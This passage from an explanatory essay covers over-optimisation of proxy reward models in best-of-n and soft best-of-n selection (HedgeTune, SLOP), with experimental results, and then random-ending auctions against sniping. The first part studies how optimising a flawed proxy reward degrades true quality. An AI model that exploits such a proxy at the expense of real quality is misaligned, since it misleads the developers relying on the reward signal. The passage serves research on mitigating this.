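
HedgeTune would return n = 6. For soft best-of-n, it searches for the λ at which true score and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the chosen answers. Sahoo and Shenk use a rolling correlation to look for the same change during training.

The calibration data need to include enough answers from the top of the proxy ranking. With n = 100, 63% of chosen answers come from the top 1% by proxy score. A developer with true scores for 200 random answers would have about two from that top 1%, so one wrong judgement could shift the estimated peak a long way.

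Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that any bounded true score either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. This is too general. Suppose the true score is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Its average under best-of-n rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. Best-of-n does have a single peak if true quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, but a developer should plot the whole curve before trusting one solution.

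A controlled test used 60,000 generated responses to one prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking at the top. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. The comparison used the same n for both methods, so it does not show that soft selection beats ordinary best-of-n with a smaller n.

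A more realistic test used small reward models trained on up to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where over-optimisation appeared, each of the three methods could reach a peak and stop there. Where optimising the proxy made results worse from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which leaves the starting model unchanged. The researchers had gold scores for about 10 million responses, far more than most developers could buy from human experts.

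### What SLOP adds

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, start from the observation that the starting model's own confidence is useful information. They give an answer y a probability proportional to

p(y)^α exp(βr(y)),

where p(y) is its probability under the starting model and r(y) is the proxy reward. An α above 1 favours answers that the model already thinks likely. With α = 2 and no reward, a 60:40 preference between two answers becomes about 69:31. Fixing α at 1 and keeping β from going below zero gives essentially HedgeTune. The full method, a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", combines any number of models and reward models in this way, each with its own weight.

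Wang and colleagues chose the weights that maximised the average gold score on 200 calibration questions. Their first experiment used multiple-choice science questions and paired a model that reads images with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. Alone, the model got 63.4% right when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. As the reward model got worse, the accuracy of the combination with β kept at or above zero fell gradually to about that level, whereas following the reward model alone would have lowered accuracy further. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, a negative β did better, because the reward model's preference had become a fairly reliable sign that an answer was wrong.

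The second experiment pooled four small language models on school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers, and all four scored them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of samples.

| Model that writes the answers | One sample | Strongest best-of-n method | SLOP, random choice | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
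| Qwen2 | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Taking the highest score beat choosing at random in every row. Once calibration has corrected the ranking, the main effect of choosing at random is to sometimes pick a worse answer. The gain from pooling was largest where a weak model wrote the answers and Phi-3.5 helped to judge them. When Gemma-3 wrote the answers, Phi-3.5 had more than three times the weight of any other model. A developer who had all four models would do better to let Phi-3.5 write the answers.

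Two hundred calibration questions were enough partly because a computer can check a mathematics answer against a known solution. Pooling also helps less when the models share errors. In Wang and colleagues' simplified theory of yes-or-no questions, four models that are each right 84% of the time have a pooled accuracy of 98% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooled accuracy is 90%, and adding more such models can't raise it above about 92%.

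### Auctions that end without warning

An institution can combine the two remedies by stopping at a random moment. The last section described salespeople and investors who changed their behaviour because they could anticipate a stop. Online auctions with a fixed end time have the same weakness, because many bidders wait until the final seconds to bid, a practice known as sniping.

Backus, Blake and colleagues describe the usual explanation in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?* Some people raise their bid only when outbid, and snipers leave them no time to respond. If a rival would pay 90 for a camera but has bid only 60 so far, a sniper can win it for a little over 60, whereas an earlier bid might push the price up to 90. The average benefit may be modest, though. In *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, Ely and Hossain (2006) bid early in some eBay auctions for new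 DVDs and late in others, and found that sniping brought a statistically significant but quite small gain.

Suppose instead that the auction ends at a random moment within a two-minute window, and the rival needs five seconds to respond. Whatever moment the sniper chooses within the window, apart from the last few seconds, the chance that the auction ends in the following five seconds is about 4%. Choosing a later moment only raises the risk that the auction closes before the sniper has bid. Samuel Pepys recorded a similar rule at a sale of ships in 1660, where bidding lasted as long as a candle burned.

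In *Sudden Termination Auctions* (2006), Füllbrunn and Sadrieh tested the rule with 216 students, who bid in groups of three for an item worth between 100 and 200 to each of them. One version had exactly six rounds. Another ended after the fifth or sixth round with equal probability. In the "candle" version, the chance of ending was 5% after the first round, 10% after the second and so on, for an average of 5.3 rounds.

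With a fixed end, the median bid of experienced bidders was below 40% of the item's value until the last round, when it jumped to almost 100%. In the candle version, it was about 100% from the first round. When the auction could end after the fifth round, about three-quarters of experienced bidders made their final bid in that round, compared with fewer than a tenth with a fixed end. But the sellers' revenue, the bidders' profits and the share of items that went to the person who valued them most did not differ significantly between the versions.

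This is good evidence that an uncertain end time leads bidders to make serious bids earlier. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, since the students had no outside reason to distort the price. Sniping can also be prevented without a random ending. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh cite earlier research on Amazon's auctions, where any late bid extended the deadline and bids did not bunch at the end.

Manipulation is a more serious concern on stock exchanges, because funds and financial contracts use the closing price. A trader who places a large order in the last second can move that price before anyone responds. In March 2009, HSBC's shares fell by about a tenth in the final moments of Hong Kong's closing auction, and the exchange soon suspended the auction. In 2016 it introduced a new version that ends at a random moment within a two-minute window. It also introduced limits on price movements then,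 so a calmer close since 2016 would not show that the random ending was responsible.
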